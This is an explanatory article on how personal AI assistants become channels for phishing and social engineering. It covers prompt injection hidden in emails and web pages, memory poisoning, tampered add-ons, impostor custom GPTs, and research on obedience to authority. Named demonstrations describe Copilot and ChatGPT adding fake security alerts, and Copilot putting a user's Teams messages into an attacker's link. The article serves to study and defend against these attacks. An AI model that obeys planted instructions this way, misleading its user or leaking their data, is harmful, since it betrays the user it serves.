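# Trust in a Familiar Personal AI Assistant as a Channel for Social Engineering

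## How a harmful request can come from a personal assistant

Social engineering means deceiving a person into doing something that harms them or their organisation, such as giving away a password, running a command or sending money. The narrowest definition of the term in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers only tricking someone into revealing information. A broader one adds fraud and unauthorised access, and describes the method as "associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust".

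Phishing is social engineering in which an attacker sends a message that appears to come from a trusted source. In the typical case described in NIST's *phishing* entry, an authentic-looking email leads the reader to a fake website. The attacker collects what the reader types there and can use it to sign in to the real site as the reader.

A personal AI assistant is a chatbot or agent (a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) that one person uses repeatedly. It often has a memory of that person and access to their accounts. Current examples include dots, which come with OpenAI's ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI's announcement of 2 December 2026, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes them as proactive assistants that learn what matters to the user and work across the user's apps. A dot might detect a price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks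 ago, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager.

Suppose someone asks such an assistant to summarise a long email from the company that stores their photos. The assistant writes three accurate lines, then adds that the account needs to be verified by Friday and gives a link to a fake sign-in page. That last line is a harmful request, meaning a request or piece of advice shown by the assistant that would harm a user who followed it. It could have entered the summary by any of three routes.

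### Text planted in what the assistant reads

The simplest possibility is that the email was ordinary phishing, written for a human reader, and the assistant summarised it faithfully without marking it as doubtful.

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a page, email or file, and the assistant that reads it wrongly treats it as instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this as social engineering aimed at the AI. Early chatbots talked only with one user, but current products combine the user's words with material from many other sources, and a third party can put instructions into that material.

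David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the weakness in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He compares it with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly built site runs them. Programmers can prevent this attack completely, because a database handles commands and data differently and the site can enforce the separation. A language model has no such separation. It receives a single run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything that came before, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, or mark outside text as such, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

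For this reason David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view a language model is "inherently confusable", and prompt injection may never go away entirely. Designers can still limit the damage, for instance by removing an assistant's access to sensitive tools while it handles email from strangers.

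*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that paired a conventional lure for the human with hidden instructions that could make the assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent.

### Tampering with memory, add-ons or the model

The email in the example may also have been harmless, and the extra line may have come from something already stored in the assistant. Many assistants now keep notes on their users between conversations. According to Microsoft (2026), these notes hold preferences, details of past projects, key contacts, recurring tasks and standing instructions. In memory poisoning, an outsider adds instructions or false facts to the notes, and the assistant later treats them as the user's own wishes. The outsider can do this with a link that opens the assistant with a request already filled in, with text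 inside a document, or by persuading the user to paste in a prompt. The attempts Microsoft found came from ordinary companies promoting themselves, and how well they worked varied between assistants and over time.

Delay makes this hard to trace. A user may click a link one week and get slanted advice several weeks later, with nothing on the screen to connect the two. Most assistants have a settings page that shows stored memories, but Microsoft's researchers think, without giving figures, that even users who suspect a problem would not know how to check or repair them.

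Attackers can also reach an assistant through its add-ons, since an assistant that books travel or searches files often relies on tools that other companies wrote. OWASP, a community led by a nonprofit foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, issued one for AI agents in December 2025. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises one of the ten entries as tampered third-party agents, tools, plugins and update channels. A tampered component need not look broken. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a test case in which changing a travel tool's written description led an agent to overstate one company's price and so steer the user to a rival. Someone who could alter a model's training data might, in principle, build the same behaviour into the model.

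### An impostor under the assistant's name

An attacker partly controls the output of a compromised assistant through what it reads, remembers, is connected to or was trained on. An attacker can also impersonate an assistant without compromising it, by copying the name, look or web address of a well-known product and waiting for people to arrive. *186 Fake AI Domains Tied to ClickFix, Search Hijacks* (Jungco, 2026) describes lookalike addresses, some of which led to harmful pages. *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who posed as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity to spread programs that steal information. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that attackers set up an impostor bot on the genuine ChatGPT website. Reading the address carefully helps against a lookalike site but not against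 that bot.

An impostor relies on a brand's reputation and usually has no information about the user. A request from a compromised assistant appears in the same window as months of earlier conversations, and may draw on the user's projects and habits. Cases of brand impersonation are therefore weaker evidence about trust in a familiar assistant than cases in which the user's own assistant delivered the request.

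### How this differs from phishing by email

People have reason to be wary of an unexpected email from outside. Li and colleagues argue that an assistant's user is in a different position, having started the exchange, handed over a task, and begun waiting for the result as a manager would. The user first asks "Is this done?" and only later, if at all, "Is this safe?" The attacker also misleads the assistant, which then misleads the user, so the request comes from a helper the user chose.

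An assistant's summary of a phishing email removes evidence of the fraud. Someone who opened the original could check the sender's address and notice awkward phrasing or a mismatched logo, but the summary may contain only a clean sentence and a link.

So far, this contrast with phishing rests more on argument than on measurement. Li and colleagues had no comparison group that received the same requests by ordinary email. The two also overlap, since skilled phishing already imitates colleagues and continues real conversations, and a proactive assistant such as a dot may start the exchange itself. Assistants can reduce risk as well. OpenAI trains its models to recognise planted instructions and scans for them automatically, and an assistant may flag an email that its user would have believed.

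An attack on an agent with access to accounts can also make it leak data or send money without any decision by its user. Attackers use social engineering when they need something from the person, such as a password, a one-time code, or a click on an approval prompt (the dialog in which an agent asks the user to allow an action). OWASP's list includes this risk as "human–agent trust exploitation", which Microsoft describes as abusing trust and authority bias to get unsafe approvals or sensitive information. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and wrote that confident, polished explanations had already misled people into approving harmful actions. They gave a named example for six of the ten risks, but not for this one.

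### Authority, familiarity and habituation

Three ideas from older research help to explain why a user might go along with such a request.

An authority cue is a sign that a request comes from an expert or someone entitled to give orders. In an email, it may be a chief executive's name or a bank's letterhead. An assistant has no rank over its user, but a fluent and confident answer can pass for expertise. Li and colleagues write that fluent and confident behaviour builds an agent's credibility as a source and makes even its malicious suggestions persuasive. They attribute automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little, to a different cause, the convenience of handing over complex tasks.

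Familiarity is the user's past experience of a sender or assistant, including a record of harmless and useful contact. Two hundred good summaries are evidence that the assistant summarises well, but they don't help the user judge whether somebody planted text in this morning's email. A teacher in Li and colleagues' experiment had once thought that AI output needed checking two or three times, but concluded after the session that "this was just fine". The session lasted about forty minutes, and the researchers call for studies that follow users over weeks or months.

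Habituation means that people pay less attention to a signal, and respond to it less, as it is repeated. It differs from familiarity with the source, since a person can stop reading warnings from a program they have never trusted. Approval prompts are likely to cause habituation. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent products on the market ask users to approve individual actions as they come up. A single programming task can produce dozens of these prompts, and the researchers say users become "OK-button machines". They base that claim on studies of browser warnings and did not run their own experiment.

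### From request to harm

Several steps separate the request from the harm. The assistant has to show the request to the user. The outcome then depends on whether the user notices that something is wrong, believes the request, and acts on it. Researchers measure different steps, and their figures are easy to confuse.

| Measure | What it counts | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | Share of recipients who open the link in a phishing message | Beginning to act |
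| Submission rate | Smaller share of recipients who then enter their credentials | Completing the act |
| Detection rate | Share of people who notice that something is wrong, whether or not they can say what | Noticing |
| Compliance rate | Share of people shown a harmful request who carry it out | Completing the act, whatever the request was |

None of these measures belief, so researchers have to ask people about it. The first two also have a different base from the last. Some recipients of a phishing email never open it, and if only half do, a click rate of 10% among all recipients is 20% among those who saw the message. A user who has just asked for a summary will probably read it, so click rates from email studies may understate how often the same people would click when using an assistant.

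In Li and colleagues' experiment, few participants noticed the attacks, but this does not show that many did what the attacker wanted. Both of the study's measures were detection rates. The first was the share of participants who answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked afterwards whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. The second was the share who could also describe correctly what had happened.

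People who notice nothing may still do nothing. The user in the photo-storage example might be busy, might put the matter off until after Friday, or might always reach that site through a bookmark. Noticing does not guarantee refusal either, since a user with a vague doubt and a deadline may click anyway. If *d* is the detection rate, *a* the share of those who notice and comply all the same, and *b* the share of those who do not notice and comply, then

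compliance rate = *d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *b*.

Suppose 10% of users notice a harmful request and a fifth of those comply anyway. If half of the other users comply, the overall compliance rate is 47%, but if only a tenth of them do, it is 11%, even though the detection rate is the same. A study that measures only the detection rate, *d*, therefore leaves the compliance rates in the two groups, *a* and *b*, unknown. Even if we assume that everyone who notices refuses, the detection rate sets only an upper limit on overall compliance, which is 90% in this example.

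## Attacks that have reached people through real assistants

Security companies have published two kinds of report about harmful requests that come from real assistants or from pages on their makers' websites. Some describe demonstrations, in which researchers attack a product themselves and usually warn its maker before publishing. Others describe real attacks, which investigators discover after criminals have sent the emails or put up the pages. The reports show that the channel exists, but they seldom give a compliance rate, because demonstrations have no victims to count and investigators of real attacks mostly learn about people who did what the attacker wanted, not those who saw the request and closed the window.

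### False security alerts in Copilot's email summaries

On 12 March 2026, the security company Permiso published *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*. It describes a demonstration in which the sender of an email added a message to the summary written by Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. The attacker writes a routine business email and appends text meant for Copilot, formatted so that the recipient does not see it. When the recipient asks for a summary, Copilot produces a normal one and then adds a section headed "Action Required", which warns of a sign-in from an unrecognised device and offers a link for securing the account.

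The panel did not distinguish the sender's words from Copilot's. The alert had the same layout and tone as the rest of the summary, and its subject was plausible because Microsoft runs both the assistant and the user's account. A reader who checked the email would have found an ordinary message with no alert, which might have made the warning look like something Copilot had detected itself.

The attack did not always work. When the added text was short and obvious, Copilot refused to summarise the email. With longer and more natural emails, the result depended on where the user asked. The summary button in Outlook, Microsoft's email program, sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the attacker's text. The Copilot chat pane beside the inbox was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams, the workplace chat program, was the most likely to give a normal summary with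 the attacker's addition at the end. Permiso gives no success rates. It points out that users think of all three as Copilot. Someone who had seen Copilot refuse a suspicious email in Outlook could easily expect the same protection in Teams.

In some tests Copilot also followed an instruction in the hidden text to look up the user's recent Teams messages, and it put material from them in the attacker's link. Clicking the link could then have sent that material to the attacker, even though the user had typed nothing and believed they were securing an account. Permiso cautions that the theft would not always succeed, because it depends on what Copilot can access and on other protections such as link scanning.

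Permiso reported the flaw to Microsoft on 23 January. Microsoft reproduced it within five days, traced part of the problem to how some programs displayed content and handled links, and finished releasing fixes on 11 March. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, lists a severity of 7.1 out of 10 and describes the flaw mainly as a way to disclose information. The score takes into account that the attack needs some action by the user, but not how many users would act.

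Permiso reported no victims. Its researcher Andi Ahmeti told a journalist that the most interesting finding was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's window (Underhill, 2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*). This is an expert's impression, since the tests measured what Copilot would display and nobody tested whether people found the same alert more convincing in a summary than in an email.

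An earlier attack on Google's Gemini was similar to the one on Copilot. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI products, described it in 2025. According to Permiso, hidden instructions in an email led Gemini to end its summary with a false security warning that seemed to come from the system.

### False account notices in ChatGPT's page summaries

In May 2026 Permiso applied the same idea to web pages. In its *ChatGPhish* attack, the victim opens a page in Firefox and uses the browser's menu to ask ChatGPT for a summary. For the main test, Permiso added the attacker's text to a software project's description on GitHub, a code-sharing site. ChatGPT summarised the project, then immediately told the user that a new device had been added to their account and gave a working link, without indicating that the link came from the page. Permiso got the same result with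 an ordinary web page it hosted itself. It blames the way ChatGPT displays outside material, not Firefox.

A second version replaced the link with a QR code. Someone using a computer can hover over a link to see where it leads, and a password manager may not fill in a password at an unfamiliar address. Scanning a QR code moves the victim to a phone, where the computer's protections don't apply. ChatGPT's website also loaded the attacker's images automatically, so the attacker learned the victim's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and when the answer appeared, even if the victim ignored the notice.

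This route avoids the spam filters and link scanners that protect an inbox, and the attacker does not have to send the victim anything. But the attacker has to wait for someone to visit the page and ask for a summary. The false notice is also slightly out of place, because a user who asked about a software project has no particular reason to expect news about their own account.

OpenAI's response was less clear than Microsoft's. Permiso sent its first report on 29 April, and OpenAI replied the next day that it needed more detail to reproduce the problem. Permiso submitted a fuller version on 1 May. The reviewers first classed it as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso's timeline ends with publication on 29 May and records no fix.

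Permiso again described no victims, and The Hacker News (2026) called the attack scenario hypothetical. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) explains that the flaw does not compromise ChatGPT itself. It lets an outsider put content into one answer, but the outsider still has to persuade the person who reads it.

### Phishing emails with instructions for the assistant

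Criminals have begun to send emails of this kind. On 7 October 2026, Barracuda, an email security company, published its analysis of the two-target campaign that Mascellino reported. The sample looked like internal correspondence because the sender's and recipient's addresses were the same. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters based on sender reputation. The visible lure was a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. If the recipient overlooked the email, the attacker could still use the hidden text to reach them through the assistant's summary.

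In another of Barracuda's examples, instructions hidden in an invoice email directed the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority action in its summary. An employee who made that change could send money to the attacker. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, explains that the attacker is trying to turn a fraudulent request into the assistant's own recommendation. If the attack worked, the employee would find the false task in a summary they had asked for, perhaps beside several real ones.

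Two weeks later another email security company, Sublime Security, saw the method in a larger attempted fraud. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company. The attackers wrote mostly to financial controllers, posed as the chief executive or a co-founder of the recipient's own organisation, and invented an earlier email thread. They offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. The visible text was ordinary invoice fraud, but invisible characters in the same message contained instructions for any agent that read the inbox.

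These emails are real attacks, but there is little evidence that their hidden text worked. Barracuda did not say how widespread its campaign was. Mascellino and Arntz describe what the text could make an assistant do, but neither cites a summary that misled an employee. Arntz adds that hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how the tool extracts and prepares the email. The Copilot tests suggest that the assistant may ignore the text even when it does reach the model. If an employee did pay one of these invoices, it would be hard to tell whether the summary or the visible email had persuaded them.

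No company announced a fix comparable to Microsoft's, because the emails were not tied to a flaw in one named product. Barracuda recommended that tools remove hidden text before a model reads it and that a person approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. Apollo Raines, a software developer whom Arntz quotes, supports removing hidden text but calls it an arms race, since each new way of encoding the text opens another hole. Human approval helps only if the approver checks the details somewhere other than the assistant's summary.

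### Add-ons and misleading approvals

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users can extend with add-ons called skills. The Hacker News reports that an audit of 3,984 skills from two online collections found at least one critical security problem in 534 of them, or 13.4%. The 534 include skills that spread malware or contained prompt injections, but also skills that exposed passwords or similar secrets, perhaps through carelessness, so the figure is not a count of skills that would make an agent deceive its owner.

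One OpenClaw technique in the same article did depend on the owner. The skill looked harmless at installation, and its setup instructions included a step for the owner to add some lines to one of the agent's own files. The attacker could later use those lines to influence the agent remotely. The step would have looked like routine configuration to the owner, and it came when people expect to follow instructions.

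Other demonstrations relied on the user's approval. Researchers hid instructions in a legitimate-looking article, which caused the agent built into the BrowserOS web browser to produce a summary that misled the user into approving an authorisation step. The developers fixed this in version 0.32.0. The security company Adversa AI demonstrated a problem with agents that write code. When a programmer opens a downloaded project, the agent asks whether they trust the folder. If the project came from an attacker, answering yes could start the attacker's program with all of the programmer's privileges. The agent's question was genuine, but it gave too little information about what the programmer was allowing.

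### "Plus 5.6", a false model on the real ChatGPT site

Attacks with confirmed victims have so far relied mainly on impostors. ChatGPT users can build custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that follow their maker's instructions, and publish them on the ChatGPT website. In September 2026 the security company Huntress found one called "Plus 5.6", a name that sounds like an official model. People who searched Google for ChatGPT saw a sponsored link to it, which led to a page with a genuine ChatGPT address.

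Keverenge reports that the bot gave much the same answer whatever the visitor typed. It said that ChatGPT had limited availability and offered a link to a "backup domain". The link led to a page outside ChatGPT that imitated the check many websites use to confirm that a visitor is human. The page told visitors to copy a command and run it on their computer. Security researchers call this method ClickFix because the attacker invents a fault and has the victim fix it. Palmer (2026) notes in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* that the method often gets past a computer's defences because the victim runs the command. In this case, the command installed a program that let the attacker search files, watch the screen and listen through the microphone.

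The attackers had written the instructions the bot followed, so they did not need a prompt injection. The false notice appeared on the usual ChatGPT page as an answer to the visitor's own message, which made it more convincing than an email in ChatGPT's name would have been. Microsoft (2026) described such emails in June. The emails threatened to downgrade the recipient's ChatGPT subscription unless they supplied a new payment method within seven days.

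Palmer writes of at least 40 infections related to the campaign. *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) quotes more careful wording from Huntress, which had responded to at least 40 incidents that stemmed from the false backup page and had confirmed that two of them came through a custom GPT. The other victims may have reached the page by the same route or by another.

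These figures don't measure how persuasive the request was. Forty incidents could mean that 80 people saw the false check and half of them ran the command, or that 40,000 saw it and one in a thousand did.

OpenAI removed the bot by 25 September, after Huntress reported it. Two days later, researchers found that the attackers had replaced it with a second one. When Zorz checked on 29 September, the second bot was still online but no longer sent people to the false check.

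### Shared chats and published pages

Attackers have also used other features of AI companies' websites for the same purpose. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes several attacks that began with conversations or pages that users can publish on those sites.

In December 2025 a Mac user searched for a way to clear disk space and found shared conversations on the real ChatGPT and Grok websites near the top of Google's results. Attackers had prompted each chatbot until it gave harmful instructions, then published the conversation and pushed it up the search rankings. Readers saw what looked like a chatbot helping someone with the same problem. The commands it gave supposedly cleaned up the computer but installed a program that steals information. IT Brew (2025) reports that Jonathan Semon, a Huntress analyst, was concerned about the method because people are so willing to trust chatbots'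 answers. His explanation is plausible, but people also copy commands from forums and help pages, and we cannot tell from a count of infections whether victims trusted the chatbot or just wanted a quick repair.

A similar attack used a shared conversation on the website of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The conversation was made to look like a guide from Apple's support staff to installing Claude on a Mac. In the case Huntress investigated, the victim clicked a sponsored search result, ran the command in the guide, and lost passwords and other credentials. Trend Micro, another security company, tracked a larger advertising campaign that also abused Claude's shared chats, and found that 67.2% of the campaign's confirmed victims were in the Asia-Pacific region. After Trend Micro reported the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts responsible, disabled the conversations and began adding protections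 to the sharing feature.

In July 2026, attackers used Claude's feature for publishing small web pages, called artifacts, to imitate the download page for the Claude desktop program. People who searched for the program on Bing found the fake page on Claude's own website. Its download button sent them to another site, which gave them malware. Anthropic labels the content of every artifact "user-generated and unverified", but the attack still reached more than 29 organisations, according to Huntress. Anthropic had removed the page by 22 July, although incidents involving the second site continued through August.

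Securonix reports that the page had received 7,100 views before its removal. Dividing 29 organisations by 7,100 views gives about 0.4%, but this is not a compliance rate. Huntress would not have known about every victim elsewhere, which would make the figure too low. It would also be too low if some people viewed the page several times, if some views came from automated programs or researchers, or if some organisations had more than one victim. It would be too high if some of the organisations reached the malware without passing through the Claude page. Even an accurate figure would apply only to people who had come to install a program and were asked to do what they already meant to do.

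## Authority: requests from superiors and from machines

Someone who gets an unexpected request to sign in again, or to change a supplier's bank details, needs a reason to comply, unlike the visitors to the false Claude download page. The reason may be that the requester seems entitled to ask. Psychologists call this legitimate authority, and it can work without any threat. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a 1974 study in which Bickman found that people obeyed a uniformed guard more than a civilian, whether or not anyone was watching them. He concluded that the guard's power most likely came from seeming legitimate.

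### Emails that appear to come from a superior

An attacker who poses as a chief executive is trying to use this kind of power. The best evidence that the tactic works is in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (Williams, Hinds and Joinson, 2018), which studied nine simulated phishing emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. The researchers rated each email for authority and urgency, and found that employees were more likely to click when an email contained authority cues. But nine is a small sample, and the emails also differed in subject and polish, so those differences could explain some of the effect.

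In another large field experiment, by contrast, authority was the least influential persuasion technique, according to Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues (2015) in *Breaching the Human Firewall*. Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014) ran that experiment for *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, sending more than 2,600 people phishing messages built on different techniques. Butavicius and colleagues contrast the result with that of Halevi and colleagues, who also sent test emails to people's real inboxes but found authority the most influential.

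Butavicius and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 121 students at an Australian university. Each student rated the same 12 emails on a five-point scale for whether it was okay to click the link. Four emails were genuine, four were ordinary phishing and four were spear phishing (phishing tailored to its recipients). Within each group of four, one email invoked authority, one used scarcity (an offer that would soon run out), one used social proof (other people had already accepted) and one used no ploy.

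Links in the authority emails got ratings about a third of a point higher than links in the scarcity and social proof emails. They rated only 0.2 points higher than links in the emails with no ploy, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the ordinary phishing emails, the one with no ploy seemed safest.

The field experiments may disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Williams and colleagues compared emails with more and less authority, whereas the ranking from Wright and colleagues' experiment compares authority with other techniques. Authority could rank last and still work better than no technique, or rank first and add very little, so the ranking alone doesn't show that authority put people off.

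The recipients' position probably matters too. An employee knows that the chief executive exists, may act on their emails most weeks, and could get in trouble for ignoring one. A student who gets a stern message from an unfamiliar university office has less reason to believe it and less to lose by ignoring it. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) cite both field studies when they write that the effects of authority and urgency vary across populations and work settings. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments sent the same authority email to both a workplace and a campus.

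Wright and colleagues' other results suggest a further reason. People were more vulnerable to messages that left them a good deal of choice, which an order from a superior normally takes away. They were less vulnerable to messages that relied on an invented shared history. A personal assistant usually makes suggestions rather than giving orders, and its history with the user is real, so an attacker who speaks through it does not need to invent one.

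Formal rank may not be all that makes a sender persuasive. In *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan*, Bukhsh, Daneva and van Sinderen (2025) asked 164 people to sort 43 emails into phishing and legitimate ones. Authority and urgency both made people more likely to accept a phishing email. But they accepted more of the phishing emails sent in the name of communication services such as Gmail and LinkedIn than of those sent in the name of government bodies, which have far more formal power. This may be because a message about an email account is more ordinary than a letter from a ministry. It is also easier to judge emails carefully in a questionnaire than while clearing an inbox at work.

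Reviews have not settled which persuasion techniques work best. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (Khadka, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which social proof worked best and others in which it was among the weakest techniques and authority among the strongest. Raywood Burke's *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility* cites a 2020 study by De Bona and Paci that found urgency more effective than authority. Urgency and authority are hard to separate outside a laboratory because a message from the boss often comes with a deadline.

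Any increase in compliance due to authority starts from a fairly low base. Hydari and colleagues analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large American university, covering 192,840 emails to 19,341 staff and faculty. The click rate was 12.47%, and the credential submission rate was 2.99% in the campaigns that recorded it. Most people did not do what the email asked, and many of them never opened it.

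In laboratory tests, people seem to do worse at detecting phishing emails that closely resemble genuine ones. Butavicius and colleagues made their spear-phishing emails identical to genuine university emails except for the link. Students judged the genuine links safe 77% of the time and the spear-phishing links safe 71% of the time. When the email invoked authority, they did no better than guessing at telling the two apart. A harmful link in an assistant's summary poses a similar problem, because everything around the link looks the same as usual.

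### Nurses and a doctor on the telephone

Clicking a link is a small act, so phishing experiments cannot show how far people will follow an authority when the danger is plain. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested this in the 1960s with nurses on night duty, who did not know they were in an experiment. According to Simply Psychology, a man calling himself Dr Smith, whom none of the nurses had met, telephoned 22 nurses and asked each to find a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. Dr Smith ordered 20 mg for a patient, said he was in a desperate hurry, and promised to sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

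The order broke the hospital's rule against telephone prescriptions, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. All but one of the nurses set out to give the drug anyway. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped those nurses before they reached a patient.

Interviews afterwards showed that detection alone would not have prevented the harm. About half of the 21 nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others, roughly ten nurses, had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. One nurse refused, so *a*, the share of those who notice and comply anyway in the earlier formula, was very high. Only one nurse had asked who Dr Smith was.

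Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. This group was different from the nurses who were telephoned, and most were students, so the size of the gap between predicted and actual obedience is uncertain. Mazzocco and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025, when 414 adults predicted how people would behave in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. They expected much less obedience than Milgram had observed, and less from themselves than from others. These findings are a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they would obey a suspicious request from their assistant.

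In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the telephone call with 18 nurses, and only two prepared to give the overdose, nearly the opposite of the earlier result. This time the caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and they were free to consult colleagues.

Three things had changed at once, and the samples were small, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The doctor's name is the least likely explanation, because a known name ought to make an order more convincing, though it could have had the opposite effect if a nurse knew the doctor's voice. The more likely explanations are knowledge of the drug and the chance to ask someone. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does can judge the order on its merits, and a colleague can confirm the doubt. With Astroten, the nurses had only the dose limit on the label to weigh against the order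 of a doctor who seemed to know better.

Knowledge and the chance to consult colleagues do not always stop people from following a wrong order, because people also have to feel able to use that chance. Simply Psychology also reports a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, in which an actor playing a senior physician gave an incorrect drug order to 48 medical teams treating a child. The team members could talk to one another, but 24 teams still followed the order. Teams followed it more often when their members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved in a more hierarchical way.

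Assistant users face both kinds of situation. An accountant who reads that a supplier has changed banks can call the supplier, and probably knows that this is a common fraud. Someone told to paste a command into their computer to fix a fault is closer to the nurse with the unfamiliar drug, since few people can read the command. Many would ask their assistant what it does. If the assistant is compromised, this is like the nurse checking the order with Dr Smith. Anyone who questioned the "Plus 5.6" bot would have had the same problem.

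### People who followed a faulty robot

Dr Smith's authority came from a profession with long training and legal powers. A machine has neither, but people sometimes follow one as if it did. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people watched a robot carry out a simple task, and the researchers then staged a fire to see whether they would follow the robot.

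Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, mostly college students, who were not told its true purpose. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each person to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it, and in some sessions made it enter the wrong room and circle twice before finding the right one. In several others it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through.

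In Robinette's experiment, every volunteer followed a robot during an emergency, even when it had just performed badly. Robinette had expected the earlier mistakes to discourage them. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of the emergency. Earlier simulations support the role of pressure, since participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes when there was no realistic emergency. The volunteers may also have had less worrying reasons to follow the robot. They were in a building that someone else managed, with a robot labelled for this purpose, and could reasonably think that the building's owners knew about a better exit. The back exit did exist, so following the robot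 was not plainly foolish.

The most useful finding for assistants is that the machine's poor record did not protect people in the evacuation. This suggests that someone can know a machine is unreliable and still do what it says when the matter seems urgent and no other source of advice is at hand. Users see their assistants make mistakes every week, but this may not keep them alert. False security alerts are written to create a sense of urgency, although a warning on a screen creates much less of it than smoke in a corridor.

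Giving reasons makes a machine more persuasive. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot if it explained itself, when its directions differed from the crowd's movement. Language models can give reasons for almost anything, including a false request.

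### Machines that give orders

An evacuation robot offers help that people want, but experiments in which a machine acts as a superior have found less obedience. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports obedience of 63% towards a humanoid robot acting as an authority figure, compared with 75% towards a person in the same role.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, examined whether people comply less with robot leaders because they doubt their legitimacy, or right to lead. According to a review on the site *CHI 2026 map*, the three studies are persuasive on this point, but the evidence is strongest for assigned roles and controlled decision tasks, and weaker for robot authority in everyday life.

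People also react badly to a machine that oversteps its position. Babel and colleagues (2024) showed 335 people an online scenario in which a humanoid delivery robot wanted to enter a lift first. People accepted the robot less when it used a command or when it went in ahead of them against their expectations. But Karli and colleagues (2023) found that, in a cooking task, very small changes in a robot's wording were enough to make it seem like a supervisor or a subordinate. An attacker who controls a few lines of an assistant's output could make changes that small.

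*When Humans Obey AI*, a preprint reporting six studies with 972 people in total, includes the experiment that most closely resembles a harmful request from a chatbot. Its main contribution is a ten-item questionnaire that measures how far someone sees AI as a legitimate authority and defers to it. In the last study, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o played the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a die-rolling task. Participants who scored higher on the questionnaire cheated more.

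This links an attitude to behavior, which most research on trust in AI does not do. It does not give a compliance rate for the whole group, and people who scored high might have cheated more without any instruction. Such tasks usually pay more for a higher reported roll. If this one did, the chatbot's instruction gave people permission to benefit themselves, whereas following a harmful request from an assistant would harm the user. Even so, the questionnaire may help identify who is most at risk. High scorers also tended to attribute human qualities to machines and to think less critically when using AI.

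Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports research suggesting that people may like a personable AI more but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. If that holds for assistants, people could be more likely to comply with a flat notice headed "Action Required", like the one Permiso produced in Copilot, than with the same request in the assistant's usual chatty voice.

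### What kind of authority an assistant has

Universities ran most of these experiments, so volunteers who followed the evacuation robot, or cheated when the chatbot told them to, may have been deferring to the researchers who had put it there. In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues distinguish between authority that comes from a robot's own apparent capabilities, which seem to deserve respect in themselves, and authority that people attribute to a person or organisation outside it. A personal assistant may have both kinds of authority, and it also has a role that the user has given it.

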